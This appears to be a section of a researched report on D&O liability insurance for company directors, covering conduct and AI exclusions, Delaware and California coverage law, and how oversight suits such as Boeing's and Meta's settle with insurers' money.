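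The rating agency AM Best expects the market to tighten (Hemenway, 2026, *D&O Market Expected to Tighten Under Pressure, Says AM Best*). Companies that want very high limits may also find fewer insurers willing to sell them. According to Lockton's *Executive Risk*, cover was still available in early 2026, but some insurers had stopped taking part in higher layers because the premiums were too low.

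### Mistakes that leave gaps

Even a programme with a high limit can leave directors exposed if the company buys the wrong mix of cover or handles a claim badly. The most serious mistakes are:

- **Relying on shared cover alone.** In the $300 million example, a company without the Side A tower would have only $20 million left for the derivative suit, and a $160 million settlement would leave its ten directors owing $14 million each.
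- **Reporting a claim late.** Arch's outer deadline is 180 days after the policy period ends if the company renews with Arch, and 60 days if it does not.
- **Settling without the insurers' consent.** Arch does not have to pay for a settlement it has not approved. Gillon and Gold warn that a Side A insurer might raise the same objection if directors settle before asking it to drop down, and advise keeping it informed throughout.
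- **Buying Side A cover that is narrower than the policies below it.** An article from PLUS, an insurance industry association, found that several DIC forms left out fines and penalties, as well as the expenses of dealing with demands to return executive pay.
- **Accepting a vague priority-of-payments clause, or none.** Lockton warns that this can lead to litigation and delay just when directors need money for their defence.
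- **Forgetting directors who leave.** If Arch's policy ends without renewal, the company has 30 days to buy more time for claims about past conduct. AIG gives retired directors unlimited time at no extra cost, but not if they leave because of a takeover or the company becomes insolvent.
- **Renewing without checking for new exclusions.** Some insurers are drafting AI exclusions that could remove cover for claims that a board failed to oversee AI risks, according to Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026).

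## When the insurer can refuse to pay

An insurer can refuse to pay a claim, even one well within the policy limit, if an exclusion applies or the company has broken the policy's terms. The exclusion for deliberate misconduct seldom prevents payment of a bad-faith claim in practice, although it sounds the most relevant. Some newer AI exclusions could remove cover for almost any oversight suit against an AI developer.

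### The conduct exclusion

Nearly every D&O policy excludes deliberate misconduct. The wording varies, but a typical clause removes cover for losses arising from a deliberately fraudulent or criminal act, a wilful violation of law, or a profit to which the insured person was not legally entitled. The clause applies only if a final, non-appealable adjudication in the underlying action establishes the misconduct.

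An adjudication is a court's decision on the facts, so an accusation, however detailed, does not let the insurer refuse to pay. Because the decision must also be final, the insurer has to keep paying the director's lawyers through the trial and any appeals. If she then loses, the insurer can stop paying, and many policies let it ask for its money back.

The "underlying action" is the case against the director, not a dispute between her and her insurer. Without those words, an insurer might wait for the shareholders' suit to settle and then try to prove fraud in a suit of its own. Clauses that apply if misconduct "in fact" occurred create the same risk. After Stanford Financial's Ponzi scheme collapsed, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that insurers could try to prove money laundering in a separate case because their exclusion used the phrase "in fact."

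Most policies also contain a severability clause, which requires the insurer to consider each director separately. If a chief executive falsifies safety tests and a jury convicts him of fraud, the insurer can refuse to pay for him, but it must still cover colleagues who did not take part. The company's own cover is usually less secure, because many policies treat the company as knowing whatever its chief executive or finance chief knew.

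A settlement ends the suit before any court decides what the directors did, and they normally deny wrongdoing in the agreement. The exclusion therefore does not apply, even if the evidence against them was strong. This gives directors a powerful reason to settle before judgment.

### Whether bad faith triggers the exclusion

If directors lost an oversight case at judgment, the court would have found that they consciously disregarded a known duty. Courts have had little chance to decide whether such disregard amounts to a "deliberately fraudulent" act, a crime or a wilful violation of law, because almost no oversight case has got that far.

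The directors' lawyers would point out that fraud means deceiving someone, and a director who knows the board should be monitoring safety but does nothing has not necessarily deceived anyone. Breaching a duty to shareholders is also not in itself a crime. In the *Walt Disney* derivative case (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can act in bad faith by intentionally neglecting their responsibilities, even if they do not mean to harm the company. Courts also read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer that drafted them, and an insurer that wanted to exclude bad faith could have done so explicitly.

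If the policy excludes "wilful violation of law", the insurer would rely on that phrase. It would argue that bad faith requires knowledge, and that a director who knowingly breaches a legal duty has wilfully violated the law. That reading would exclude every oversight judgment from cover, which seems too broad for a phrase that usually appears beside fraud and crime.

The insurer's argument is stronger if the directors knew that the company itself was breaking the law. If a court found after trial that the Regions Bank directors had knowingly prolonged an unlawful practice for money, the insurer would have a good case for refusing to pay. It would have an even better case against directors who had lied to regulators about the practice.

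The exclusion probably does not apply to directors who ignored a danger without knowing of any illegality. An AI developer's board could do that if no binding safety rule covered the danger. Its directors could then lose at trial, with the court finding the state of mind that oversight liability requires, and still have insurance for the judgment up to the policy limit.

### Insuring fraud in Delaware and California

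Even if the policy covers deliberate wrongdoing, the law may not allow the insurer to pay for it. The leading Delaware case on this question is the state supreme court's 2021 decision in *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock*.

David Murdock, chief executive and a director of the fruit company Dole, bought out its other shareholders in 2013. Shareholders sued, and after a trial the Court of Chancery found that he and another executive had breached their duty of loyalty and committed fraud to lower the price. It put the damages at about $148 million. The parties settled before the court entered a final judgment. Investors who had sold their shares before the buyout brought a separate securities suit, which settled for $74 million. The insurer RSUI, which had sold Dole $10 million of cover above $75 million of other insurance, refused to contribute.

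RSUI argued that California law applied because Dole had its headquarters there and had bought the policy there. The court chose Delaware law, holding that the state of incorporation will usually have the closest connection to a D&O policy, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. That state's law determines directors' duties and the company's power to insure its directors.

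The court then rejected RSUI's argument that public policy forbids insurance for a person's own fraud, relying on section 145(g) and the great weight Delaware gives to freedom of contract. The conduct exclusion did not bar coverage either. The Chancery judge had found fraud in a detailed opinion, but the parties settled before that opinion could become a final adjudication, and no court had made any finding in the securities suit.

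RSUI also wanted to pay only for the part of the settlements that its policy covered. The court applied the "larger settlement rule", under which the insurer owes the whole settlement unless the uncovered claims made it bigger. RSUI had to pay its full $10 million.

Insurers can still write stricter policies. *The Delaware Supreme Court's Murdock Coverage Ruling is a Challenge for D&O Insurers* (Casarino, Kassak and colleagues, 2021) advises insurers of Delaware companies to consider revising their policy forms.

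California limits what insurers may cover. Section 533 of its Insurance Code provides that an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's wilful act, and the courts treat this as part of every policy. The rule does not require a final finding in the underlying suit, so an insurer can raise it after a settlement, even if the settlement would not trigger a conduct exclusion. The insurer can still pay for the director's defence, and one person's wilful act does not remove cover for innocent colleagues.

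California courts generally require more than recklessness. The person must have meant to cause harm or have known that harm was highly likely. A director who approved a product's release knowing that it was about to injure people might meet that test, but one who never asked for safety reports probably would not.

Anthropic, like Dole, is a Delaware company with its headquarters in California. Under *Murdock*, a Delaware court would probably apply Delaware law to its directors' insurance. *Murdock* would not bind a California court, so an insurer might try to sue there first. Many policies reduce this risk with a clause that applies the law of whichever relevant state is most favourable to cover.

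### False applications, late notice and suits by insiders

An insurer can rescind a policy, which cancels it from the start, if the company obtained it with a false statement that mattered to the insurer's decision to sell it. Applications often include the company's public filings, so a false claim about safety testing in those filings could give the insurer grounds to rescind years later. Severability clauses usually protect directors who did not know that the statement was false, but under some clauses these directors can still lose coverage if the person who signed the application knew. In 2004 a federal court allowed an insurer to rescind the whole policy of the clothing company Cutter & Buck because the finance chief who signed the application knew the company's accounts were wrong. Many Side A policies rule out rescission.

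Companies are more likely to make honest mistakes when answering an insurer's questions about AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* warns that even careful answers about how a company uses AI may be out of date before the next renewal.

In many states, an insurer can refuse a claim under a claims-made policy because the company missed the reporting deadline, even if the delay did not harm the insurer. A company with twenty insurers in its tower therefore has to notify all of them on time. Harvard University lost $15 million of excess cover for the lawsuit over its admissions policy because it told its primary insurer but did not formally notify the excess insurer, Zurich, until well after the deadline. Harvard argued that Zurich must have known about such a famous case, but the courts ruled for Zurich.

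The rule that combines related claims makes the consequences of failing to report a claim worse. If a company fails to report a shareholder's demand letter in 2026, and a derivative suit over the same events follows in 2027, the insurer may treat the suit as part of the 2026 claim and refuse to pay for either.

Insured-versus-insured clauses exclude suits by one insured against another, so that a company cannot collect on its insurance by arranging to sue its own directors. Taken literally, such a clause would also exclude derivative suits, because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf. Most policies therefore make an exception for derivative suits brought without help from an insured person. Former directors and officers are usually insured persons too. If an AI company's former head of safety had been an officer and helped the plaintiffs prepare their complaint, the insurer could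 argue that the exception no longer applied, though many policies permit help from whistleblowers.

An insurer may also refuse to pay when the company is insolvent, because a trustee who sues the directors is asserting the company's own claims, which the policy may exclude. Modern policies usually make an exception for suits by trustees and creditors' committees, but coverage depends on the exact wording. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the insurers of Capitol Bancorp, a failed bank holding company, owed nothing for a suit by a trust that had received the company's claims under its bankruptcy plan.

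### Injuries, deaths and professional services

D&O policies normally exclude claims for bodily injury and property damage, because companies buy general liability insurance for those. A narrow exclusion applies only to claims "for" bodily injury, such as a suit by a victim's family, while a broad one applies to any claim "arising out of" it and could therefore bar coverage for a derivative suit over a fatal accident. The broad wording could have barred coverage for *Marchand* and the suits over Boeing's crashes.

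Good policies solve this by opening the exclusion with "for", or by exempting derivative suits, securities suits and Side A losses from it. The opening words of other exclusions matter in the same way. Orr and Fine (2026), in *Directors and officers (D&O) liability*, advise companies that cannot get lower prices to press insurers for narrower wording.

Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh, in *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, warn that D&O exclusions for professional services can also reach shareholder and derivative suits that follow an AI failure. A company that sells AI models for medical or legal work could lose cover for a shareholders' suit in this way, and for customers' claims as well if its professional liability policy excludes AI.

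### Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it called an absolute AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including D&O. According to the full text in National Law Review, it removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" a long list of matters, starting with any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone.

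Suppose an AI developer's safety staff warn the board that a new model can help criminals break into hospital networks. The board does nothing, criminals use the model, and patients die. The developer pays $2 billion to victims and regulators, and shareholders sue the directors to recover the money. The table compares the main parts of the exclusion with what the shareholders would probably allege.

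| Berkley excludes claims arising from | Likely allegation |
|---|---|
| Use or development of AI by anyone | Criminals used the developer's model |
| Inadequate AI policies or procedures, or none | The board had no system for reporting dangerous capabilities |
| Breach of any duty over the development, deployment or containment of AI | The directors consciously ignored a warning |
| A product that incorporates AI | The model was the company's main product |
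| Violation of a law regulating AI | The company broke safety rules |
| A demand or legal requirement to assess or monitor AI risks | A regulator had asked the company to investigate |

Any one of these would be enough for the insurer to refuse to pay. The items on inadequate procedures and breach of duty nearly describe the two kinds of oversight claim. Berkley also excludes claims over statements about AI, so it could refuse to pay for a securities suit over the same disaster.

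The exclusion applies to alleged conduct as well as actual conduct and requires no final finding. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay the directors' lawyers from the start, and the exclusion would still apply if the case settled. The severability rule for deliberate misconduct would not help either, so a director who had argued for delaying the model would have no more cover than one who ignored the warning.

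Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition is almost identical to one adopted in 2023 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Critics have mainly objected that it is vague and broad. The law firm Hunton imagines an insurer refusing a securities claim because someone drafted the disclosure in Microsoft Word, which offers AI suggestions on grammar and style. A supermarket that uses software to forecast demand might reasonably dispute the definition, but an AI developer could hardly do so.

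Its directors would need other arguments. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from lawyers who represent policyholders, offers several:

- **Courts read exclusions narrowly.** This helps if AI was incidental to the claim. It would not help much in the hospital example, and Delaware courts have held that "arising out of" requires only some meaningful link.
- **An insurer must defend the whole suit if any part of it may be covered.** This applies to policies that oblige the insurer to provide a defence. Large public companies' D&O policies usually just reimburse legal costs, and the insurer can try to separate covered from uncovered ones. The larger settlement rule might help more, if the same settlement also ended claims unrelated to AI.
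- **An exclusion cannot remove nearly all the cover the policy promises.** This is the developer's best argument, because AI is its whole business. The insurer would reply that the policy still covers disputes over such things as executive pay, accounting or the price of a merger.
- **Older policies without the exclusion may still apply.** This is true of general liability policies that cover injuries during the policy year, whenever the victim sues. Most D&O policies are claims-made, so a new suit would face the current policy's exclusions.

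If an insurer offers a developer a renewal with a new AI exclusion, the developer should consider reporting known problems to it before the old policy ends, so that later suits over those problems fall under the old terms.

Other insurers use narrower wording. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) quotes a clause that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's own use of generative AI. Under that clause, the directors in the hospital example could argue that criminals, not the company, had used the model, but that argument would not be available under Berkley's version.

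### How common AI exclusions are

Reports that AI exclusions are spreading often concern insurance other than directors' liability. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Jergler (2026) describes them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to separate policies for products and completed work. A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the exclusions.

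These forms do not change D&O policies, but they could make an oversight suit larger. If a developer's general liability insurer refuses to pay people injured through its model, the company bears that loss, and shareholders can try to recover it from the directors. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers are nervous because a single faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and there are few past losses from which to estimate the cost. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

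Explicit AI exclusions were still unusual in D&O insurance in the second half of 2026. *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026) reports that panellists at a July event held by the broker Willis called them rare. In September, The D&O Diary (2026), an industry blog, wrote that some insurers were "flirting" with them. It described them as unlikely to become widespread in a soft market, in which insurers compete with low prices and generous terms, but said they could spread if the market hardened. Primary prices rose slightly in the second quarter of 2026, which may be an early sign of hardening.

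Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* gives a more worrying account. The law firm reports that several insurers have introduced absolute exclusions in D&O and related policies, and that others are reducing cover in less visible ways, through new definitions or stricter readings of existing terms. Both accounts can be true, since a few insurers may offer an exclusion that most buyers refuse. But brokers and law firms have services to sell, and none of these sources gives the share of D&O policies that contain such an exclusion.

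Insurance professionals disagree about whether D&O policies need to change to deal with AI. In a survey of 250 of them, which The D&O Diary (2026) conducted with the insurer Allianz and published in August, 55.6% thought the policies needed amending. However, most of those who added written comments thought current policies were broadly adequate. Some who favoured changes wanted insurers to confirm that their policies covered AI claims.

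Insurers have particular reason to worry about derivative suits, which can leave them paying for AI losses they never meant to cover. Shareholders of Adobe, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple have filed such suits, alleging that managers knowingly used copyrighted works to develop AI, which led copyright holders to sue the companies. The D&O Diary notes that a D&O policy would not normally cover copyright liability, but presumably does cover a suit against directors for causing it.

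Most of this evidence concerns companies that use AI or sell it alongside other products, so it may be a poor guide to the policy terms for a company whose main business is developing the most capable models.

### AI exclusions in Side A policies

There is little public evidence on whether dedicated Side A policies contain AI exclusions. If an underlying policy had an AI exclusion, a Side A insurer using a form like AIG's, which keeps only the conduct exclusion, would drop down and pay. A Side A insurer could still add its own AI exclusion.

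If only the shared policies in the earlier $300 million example contained Berkley's exclusion, the ten directors would have just the $150 million of Side A coverage, and a $160 million derivative settlement would leave each of them owing $1 million. If the Side A policies also had the exclusion, the directors would have no insurance and would owe $16 million each.

Excess insurers usually adopt the primary policy's terms, so an exclusion in that policy can affect the whole shared tower. If only one excess insurer adds an exclusion, it affects only that insurer's layer, but it can still leave a gap in the middle of the tower. A lawyer checking a director's cover should read every policy in the tower, including the endorsements.

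### Negotiating an AI exclusion

Fehling and colleagues say AI exclusions are relatively easy to avoid because they are not yet standard, and advise companies to ask for their removal or change insurers. Haynes Boone cautions that success depends partly on how important the customer is to the insurer and how close the broker is to the insurer.

In a 2026 podcast from Lowenstein Sandler, a speaker said that insurers were largely failing to impose cryptocurrency exclusions on D&O policies because customers could move to competitors willing to cover the risk. AI developers may find it harder to avoid exclusions by switching insurers if they need hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, because a tower of policies that large may need twenty willing insurers.

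If the insurer will not remove the exclusion, the next best result is an exception for derivative suits and all Side A losses. The company could also ask the insurer to replace "arising out of" with "for" and to limit the exclusion to the company's own use of AI. Narrowing the definition of AI would help a developer very little.

Specialist AI insurance is unlikely to fill the gap for directors. Munich Re and Armilla, which works with Lloyd's of London, sell policies for AI risks, but a policy that pays when a model fails does not necessarily pay when shareholders sue the board. Fenwick suggests using a captive insurer to cover AI-related claims that commercial policies exclude. A rich developer could protect its directors this way, within Delaware's limits on captives, even if no outside insurer would cover them.

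## Why oversight suits settle with insurers' money

Oversight suits that survive dismissal usually settle before trial, though the parties may spend years preparing for one. In the largest cases, insurers have typically paid the whole settlement.

### What each party wants

A settlement within the insurance limit costs the directors nothing, lets them keep denying wrongdoing and spares them from testifying in public about what they knew. A judgment could exceed their cover or include a final finding that allows the insurers to stop paying. The directors therefore want the insurers to accept almost any offer within the limit.

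The shareholders' lawyers work for a share of the recovery and earn nothing if they lose. They want a sum they can collect, and insurers can pay $100 million far more easily than ten directors can. The lawyers also earn more when a settlement includes money. Cornerstone Research studied 164 derivative settlements that accompanied securities class actions. The median fee was $3.1 million when the company received money and $0.8 million when it received only governance reforms.

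Insurers pay the directors' lawyers whether or not the directors win, so a settlement saves the insurers the cost of a trial. If the directors lose, the insurers may owe the full policy limit. An insurer that refuses a reasonable settlement offer can end up owing more than the limit, which discourages insurers from risking a trial to avoid an expensive settlement.

### Offers within the policy limit

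Suppose a director has $10 million of insurance and faces a $100 million claim, which the plaintiffs offer to settle for $10 million. If the insurer refuses and she loses at trial, the insurer still owes only $10 million under the policy and she owes the other $90 million, so by refusing, the insurer puts her money at risk.

Most American courts therefore hold an insurer liable for the whole judgment if it unreasonably refused to settle within the policy limit. In *Crisci v. Security Insurance Co.* (1967), a leading case, a tenant fell through a staircase and sued her landlady, who had $10,000 of cover. The insurer rejected a $9,000 settlement offer. A jury awarded $101,000, and the California Supreme Court held the insurer liable for all of it.

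Plaintiffs' lawyers use this rule by making a policy-limits demand, which is an offer to settle for no more than the available cover, usually with a deadline. The directors' lawyers then urge the insurers to accept and warn them that they may owe the whole judgment if they refuse.

It is less clear how the rule applies to a large D&O tower. Courts developed it for insurers that control the defence, while D&O insurers of large companies usually just reimburse legal costs. But their policies typically forbid them to unreasonably withhold consent to a settlement. States disagree about whether an unreasonable refusal is enough or the insurer must have acted in bad faith. An insurer high in the tower can also argue that it owes nothing until the insurers below it have paid.

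### A $20 billion loss and $300 million of cover

In a hypothetical case, a company loses $20 billion in a disaster, and shareholders have a 20% chance of winning a judgment for the full amount against its ten directors. Each director is worth $20 million, and they share $300 million of insurance. If the case went to trial, the insurers would spend $20 million on the defence, which would count towards the $300 million limit, and the shareholders' lawyers would spend $30 million.

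A 20% chance of recovering the full loss would be worth $4 billion. But even if the shareholders win, the company can collect only the remaining $280 million of insurance and the directors' combined wealth of $200 million. A 20% chance of that $480 million is worth $96 million. Subtracting trial costs leaves $66 million, so the company and its shareholders' lawyers would together do better, on average, with any settlement above that amount.

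The insurers have a 20% chance of paying the full $300 million and an 80% chance of paying only the $20 million in defence costs. Their expected payment is therefore $76 million, so they should accept any settlement below that. The table shows how this range changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Least the plaintiffs should accept | Most the insurers should pay |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn loss, $300m of cover | $66m | $76m |
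| $2bn loss, $300m of cover | $66m | $76m |
| $20bn loss, $600m of cover | $126m | $136m |
| $20bn loss, $300m of cover, 1% chance that the insurers must pay the whole judgment if the directors lose | $105m | $115m |
| $20bn loss, $300m of cover, a judgment certain to trigger the conduct exclusion | $10m | $20m |

The range would stay the same if the loss were one-tenth as large, because either loss is far more than the plaintiffs could collect. Doubling the insurance cover would add $60 million to both figures.

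The size of the loss does matter if the insurers might have to pay the whole judgment because they refused to settle. A 1% chance of that adds about $39 million to the range when the loss is $20 billion, but only about $3 million when it is $2 billion. If the chance reached about 6%, the insurers facing the $20 billion claim would do better to pay the full $300 million to settle.

This pressure is much weaker above the limit. If the plaintiffs demanded $350 million, the insurers could offer their $300 million and leave the directors to pay the rest. Each director would have to pay $5 million, but her average loss from going to trial is only $4 million. Some directors would pay extra to avoid the risk of ruin, but the plaintiffs cannot count on that. A very large loss can therefore raise a settlement towards the limit, but seldom beyond it.

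In the last row, the insurers are certain that a judgment against the directors would trigger the conduct exclusion. They would owe only the defence costs whether the directors won or lost, so they would prefer a trial to any settlement above $20 million. The directors would lose everything in a $20 billion judgment with or without insurance. If the judgment were for $200 million, however, they would pay nothing unless the exclusion applied, in which case they would pay all of it.

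Insurers can rarely be that certain, because courts have hardly considered whether bad-faith oversight triggers the exclusion. Refusing to settle is also risky, because the policy would have covered a settlement and the directors could accuse the insurers of forcing a trial to escape paying. Insurers are therefore more likely to use the exclusion to bargain for a discount. If they thought the exclusion had an even chance of applying after a judgment, the most they should pay in the example would fall from $76 million to $48 million.

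### Broadcom's insurers settle for less than their limits

The chipmaker Broadcom reached a settlement of this kind in 2009. Shareholders had accused its directors and officers of backdating stock options, or recording them as granted on an earlier day when the share price was lower, which made the options worth more. The case raised the same insurance questions as an oversight suit, though it was not one.

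Broadcom had $100 million of combined cover and another $100 million of Side A cover above it. According to Insurance Journal, the insurers agreed to fund a $118 million settlement. Each paid less than its full limit and in return gave up any arguments it might have had for refusing to pay. The Side A insurers contributed $40 million, with each successive layer paying less than the one below, leaving $78 million for the insurers in the combined tower. The Side A insurers therefore paid even though the layers beneath them had not paid in full, which a strict reading of the terms of a tower would not require.

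Side A insurers would have refused to reimburse Broadcom for its own legal costs. But the shareholders brought a derivative suit to recover those costs from the individual defendants. Because Side A covers derivative settlements, the insurers could then pay for them.

Broadcom gained only about $63 million in new money from the $118 million settlement. It had already received $43.3 million of the total as reimbursement for earlier expenses, and it paid the shareholders' lawyers $11.5 million. Its claims for reimbursement over the affair exceeded $130 million. The settlement did not include two of the company's founders, and the suit against them continued.

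### Boeing's $237.5 million settlement

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, and flight control software called MCAS had forced their noses down. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not adequately explained it to pilots or regulators. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn recounted in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) that Boeing in 2020 put the cost at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation.

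Pension funds from New York and Colorado led the derivative suit. Before filing, they used their right to inspect company records to obtain about 44,100 documents. The documents helped them allege that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

On September 7, 2021, Vice Chancellor Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against Boeing's directors to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She held that the funds had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure, namely that the board lacked a reporting system and that it disregarded a red flag, the Lion Air crash. She dismissed the claims against the officers. The ruling did not find any director liable.

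The parties had started mediation four days earlier, and they reached a deal in principle on October 6. The price took several weeks to negotiate, because every insurer in every layer had to approve each change. Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action* (2021) told shareholders that the defendants' insurers would pay $237.5 million, less the plaintiffs' legal fees and expenses. Neither the directors nor Boeing had to contribute, according to AP's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021).

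Boeing had $550 million of D&O insurance, made up of $280 million of combined cover and $270 million of Side A, and the funds suing its directors settled for 43% of the total. At the approval hearing, the funds' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, explained why they had not held out for more. He thought it would be very hard to prove that bad-faith oversight had caused the first crash. The better claim was that the directors should have acted between the two crashes, but grounding the aircraft then would still have cost Boeing a great deal. The damages he could hope to prove were therefore far below $20 billion, though probably still above the insurance limit.

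Delay would also have reduced the available insurance. Friedlander expected the board to appoint a special litigation committee, a group of directors with the power to take over the suit. The committee's work would have paused the case, perhaps for a long time, while legal costs and a separate securities suit used up the insurance. The committee might then have settled for less.

The payment was about 1.2% of Boeing's $20 billion loss. That percentage understates the settlement, since much of the loss had little to do with the claim Friedlander thought he could prove. But it shows that shareholders may recover little of the damage from a disaster, even with a strong claim and an unusually large insurance programme.

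A derivative settlement needs a judge's approval because it ends the claims of the company and of shareholders who took no part in the negotiations. In Delaware, the judge weighs the claims the company gives up against what it gets and asks whether a reasonable plaintiff could have accepted the terms. The judge also checks that the lead shareholders and their lawyers have not put their own interests first, but does not have to find that the settlement was the best possible.

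Walter Ryan, who owned about $6 million of Boeing shares, objected that the insurers were paying too little and the directors were paying nothing. His lawyer, Clinton Krislov, noted that the former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had left with $62 million. Krislov argued that even $1 million from him would have sent a signal to other directors.

Friedlander replied that the insurers and directors would not have agreed to a settlement that combined insurance money with personal payments. He had an interest in defending his own deal, and Krislov complained that the funds had never asked for such payments. Still, the claim is plausible, since each director could have refused to sign. Individuals have contributed to some other settlements, however, so the claim does not hold in every case.

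Zurn approved the settlement. She called insurance "the only source of any meaningful recovery" and considered the money and reforms more valuable than personal contributions. She also doubted that she had the power to reject an otherwise reasonable settlement for lacking an admission of guilt. A judge who reviews settlements this way protects the company's recovery rather than the deterrent effect on directors, and so has little reason to insist that directors pay with their own money.

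**Governance terms and fees.** Boeing agreed to several changes, mostly for four years:

- It would add a director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors on the board.
- Its bylaws would require different people to serve as chair and chief executive.
- Its chief aerospace safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year.
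- An ombudsperson would hear employees' safety concerns in confidence for five years.
- Executive pay would continue to reflect safety performance.

In its *Order and Final Judgment* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $18.26 million, or 7.7% of the payment. This was a low fee for a case of this size, and it left Boeing about $219 million. Later in 2022, the parties agreed to settle further shareholder claims over the crashes for another $6.25 million, which insurers were to pay Boeing, according to the company's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative and Class Actions*.

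### Meta settles on the second day of trial

The suit against Meta's directors went much further before the insurers paid. In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, promised federal regulators that it would get users' permission before sharing their data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica nevertheless obtained data on tens of millions of users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion fine. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to stop the privacy violations, and of agreeing to such a large fine to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

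The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery, shows that the parties settled only after the trial began. The plaintiffs had obtained more than nine million pages of documents and questioned 27 witnesses. Four all-day mediation sessions with Layn Phillips, the former federal judge who had mediated the Boeing case, failed to produce a settlement. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the next morning the parties accepted a mediator's proposal to settle.

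The *Marchand* trial, which ended in March 2026, was the first oversight trial in the Court of Chancery to run to completion, because Meta's trial had stopped after one day.

The agreement required the defendants to have their insurers pay $190 million, including the plaintiffs' legal fees. The directors admitted nothing and kept any claims they had against the insurers. The plaintiffs' lawyers could request up to 30% of the payment, or $57 million. Meta also agreed to adopt a code of conduct for directors covering conflicts of interest and legal compliance, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The court approved the settlement on April 7, 2026.

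Zuckerberg was worth more than $200 billion and could have paid any likely judgment himself, so a lack of collectable money cannot explain the $190 million settlement. The shareholders originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). If they expected to win that much at trial, settling would have beaten the average trial outcome only if their chance of winning was below 3%. They may have thought their chances were better but expected much lower damages, or they may have wanted to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

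The law gave the plaintiffs in the Meta suit reason for caution. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* quotes the law professor Eric Talley, who thought the judge would not have had to stretch to rule for Zuckerberg, because oversight claims are so hard to win. A director with a good chance of winning may refuse to pay anything himself but has little reason to stop his insurers from paying, so insurance makes settlement easier even when the defendant is rich.

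### Other large oversight settlements

Settlements this large are exceptional. Only 39 of the 164 derivative settlements in the Cornerstone Research sample brought the company any money, and the median payment among those was $9.2 million. Payments were more common in serious cases, judging by the related securities class actions, which settled for a median of $38.2 million when the derivative settlement included money and $12.2 million when it did not. The sample covers several kinds of derivative suits and excludes oversight suits without a related securities class action.

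The table lists some of the largest oversight settlements. It gives only the main known cost to each company, which may be well below its full loss. A dash means the governance terms are unconfirmed.

| Company and year | Failure and main known cost | Payment | Who paid | Governance terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, 2019 | Unauthorised customer accounts; $3bn federal settlement in 2020 | $240m | Insurers | Reforms and recovered pay, valued at $80m |
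| McKesson, 2020 | Opioid distribution; $150m federal penalty in 2017, followed by much larger settlements | $175m | Unconfirmed, probably insurers | – |
| Boeing, 2021 | 737 MAX crashes; more than $20bn | $237.5m | Insurers | Safety expertise on the board, safety reporting, ombudsperson |
| FirstEnergy, 2022 | Bribery of Ohio politicians; $230m criminal penalty | $180m | Insurers | Departure of six directors, board oversight of lobbying |
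| Cardinal Health, 2022 | Opioid distribution; about $6bn in settlements | $124m | Unconfirmed, probably insurers | – |
| Walmart, 2024 | Opioid sales at pharmacies; $3.1bn settlement | $123m | Apparently insurers | – |
| Meta, 2025 (approved 2026) | Privacy violations; $5bn fine | $190m | Insurers | Code of conduct for directors |

The amounts for companies other than Boeing and Meta come from a list kept by The D&O Diary. The evidence about who paid varies in quality, and for Boeing and Meta it comes from court papers. The D&O Diary's *Derivative Settlements* reports that insurance was to fund FirstEnergy's settlement, while its *Walmart Opioid-Related Duty of Oversight Derivative Suit Settled for $123 Million* (2024) says only that the same appears true of Walmart's.

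The Wells Fargo settlement matches, in amount and allegations, the $240 million Side A payment that Chubb lists for an unnamed bank. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that worked on both cases, also calls Boeing's settlement the second-largest that insurers had funded, which is consistent with Wells Fargo's being the largest. For McKesson and Cardinal Health, "unconfirmed" does not mean the parties kept the payer secret.

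The stated value of a settlement is sometimes money the company will spend rather than receive. Alphabet's 2025 settlement of a suit over its competition practices has a stated value of $500 million, which Alphabet itself will spend on governance reforms over ten years.

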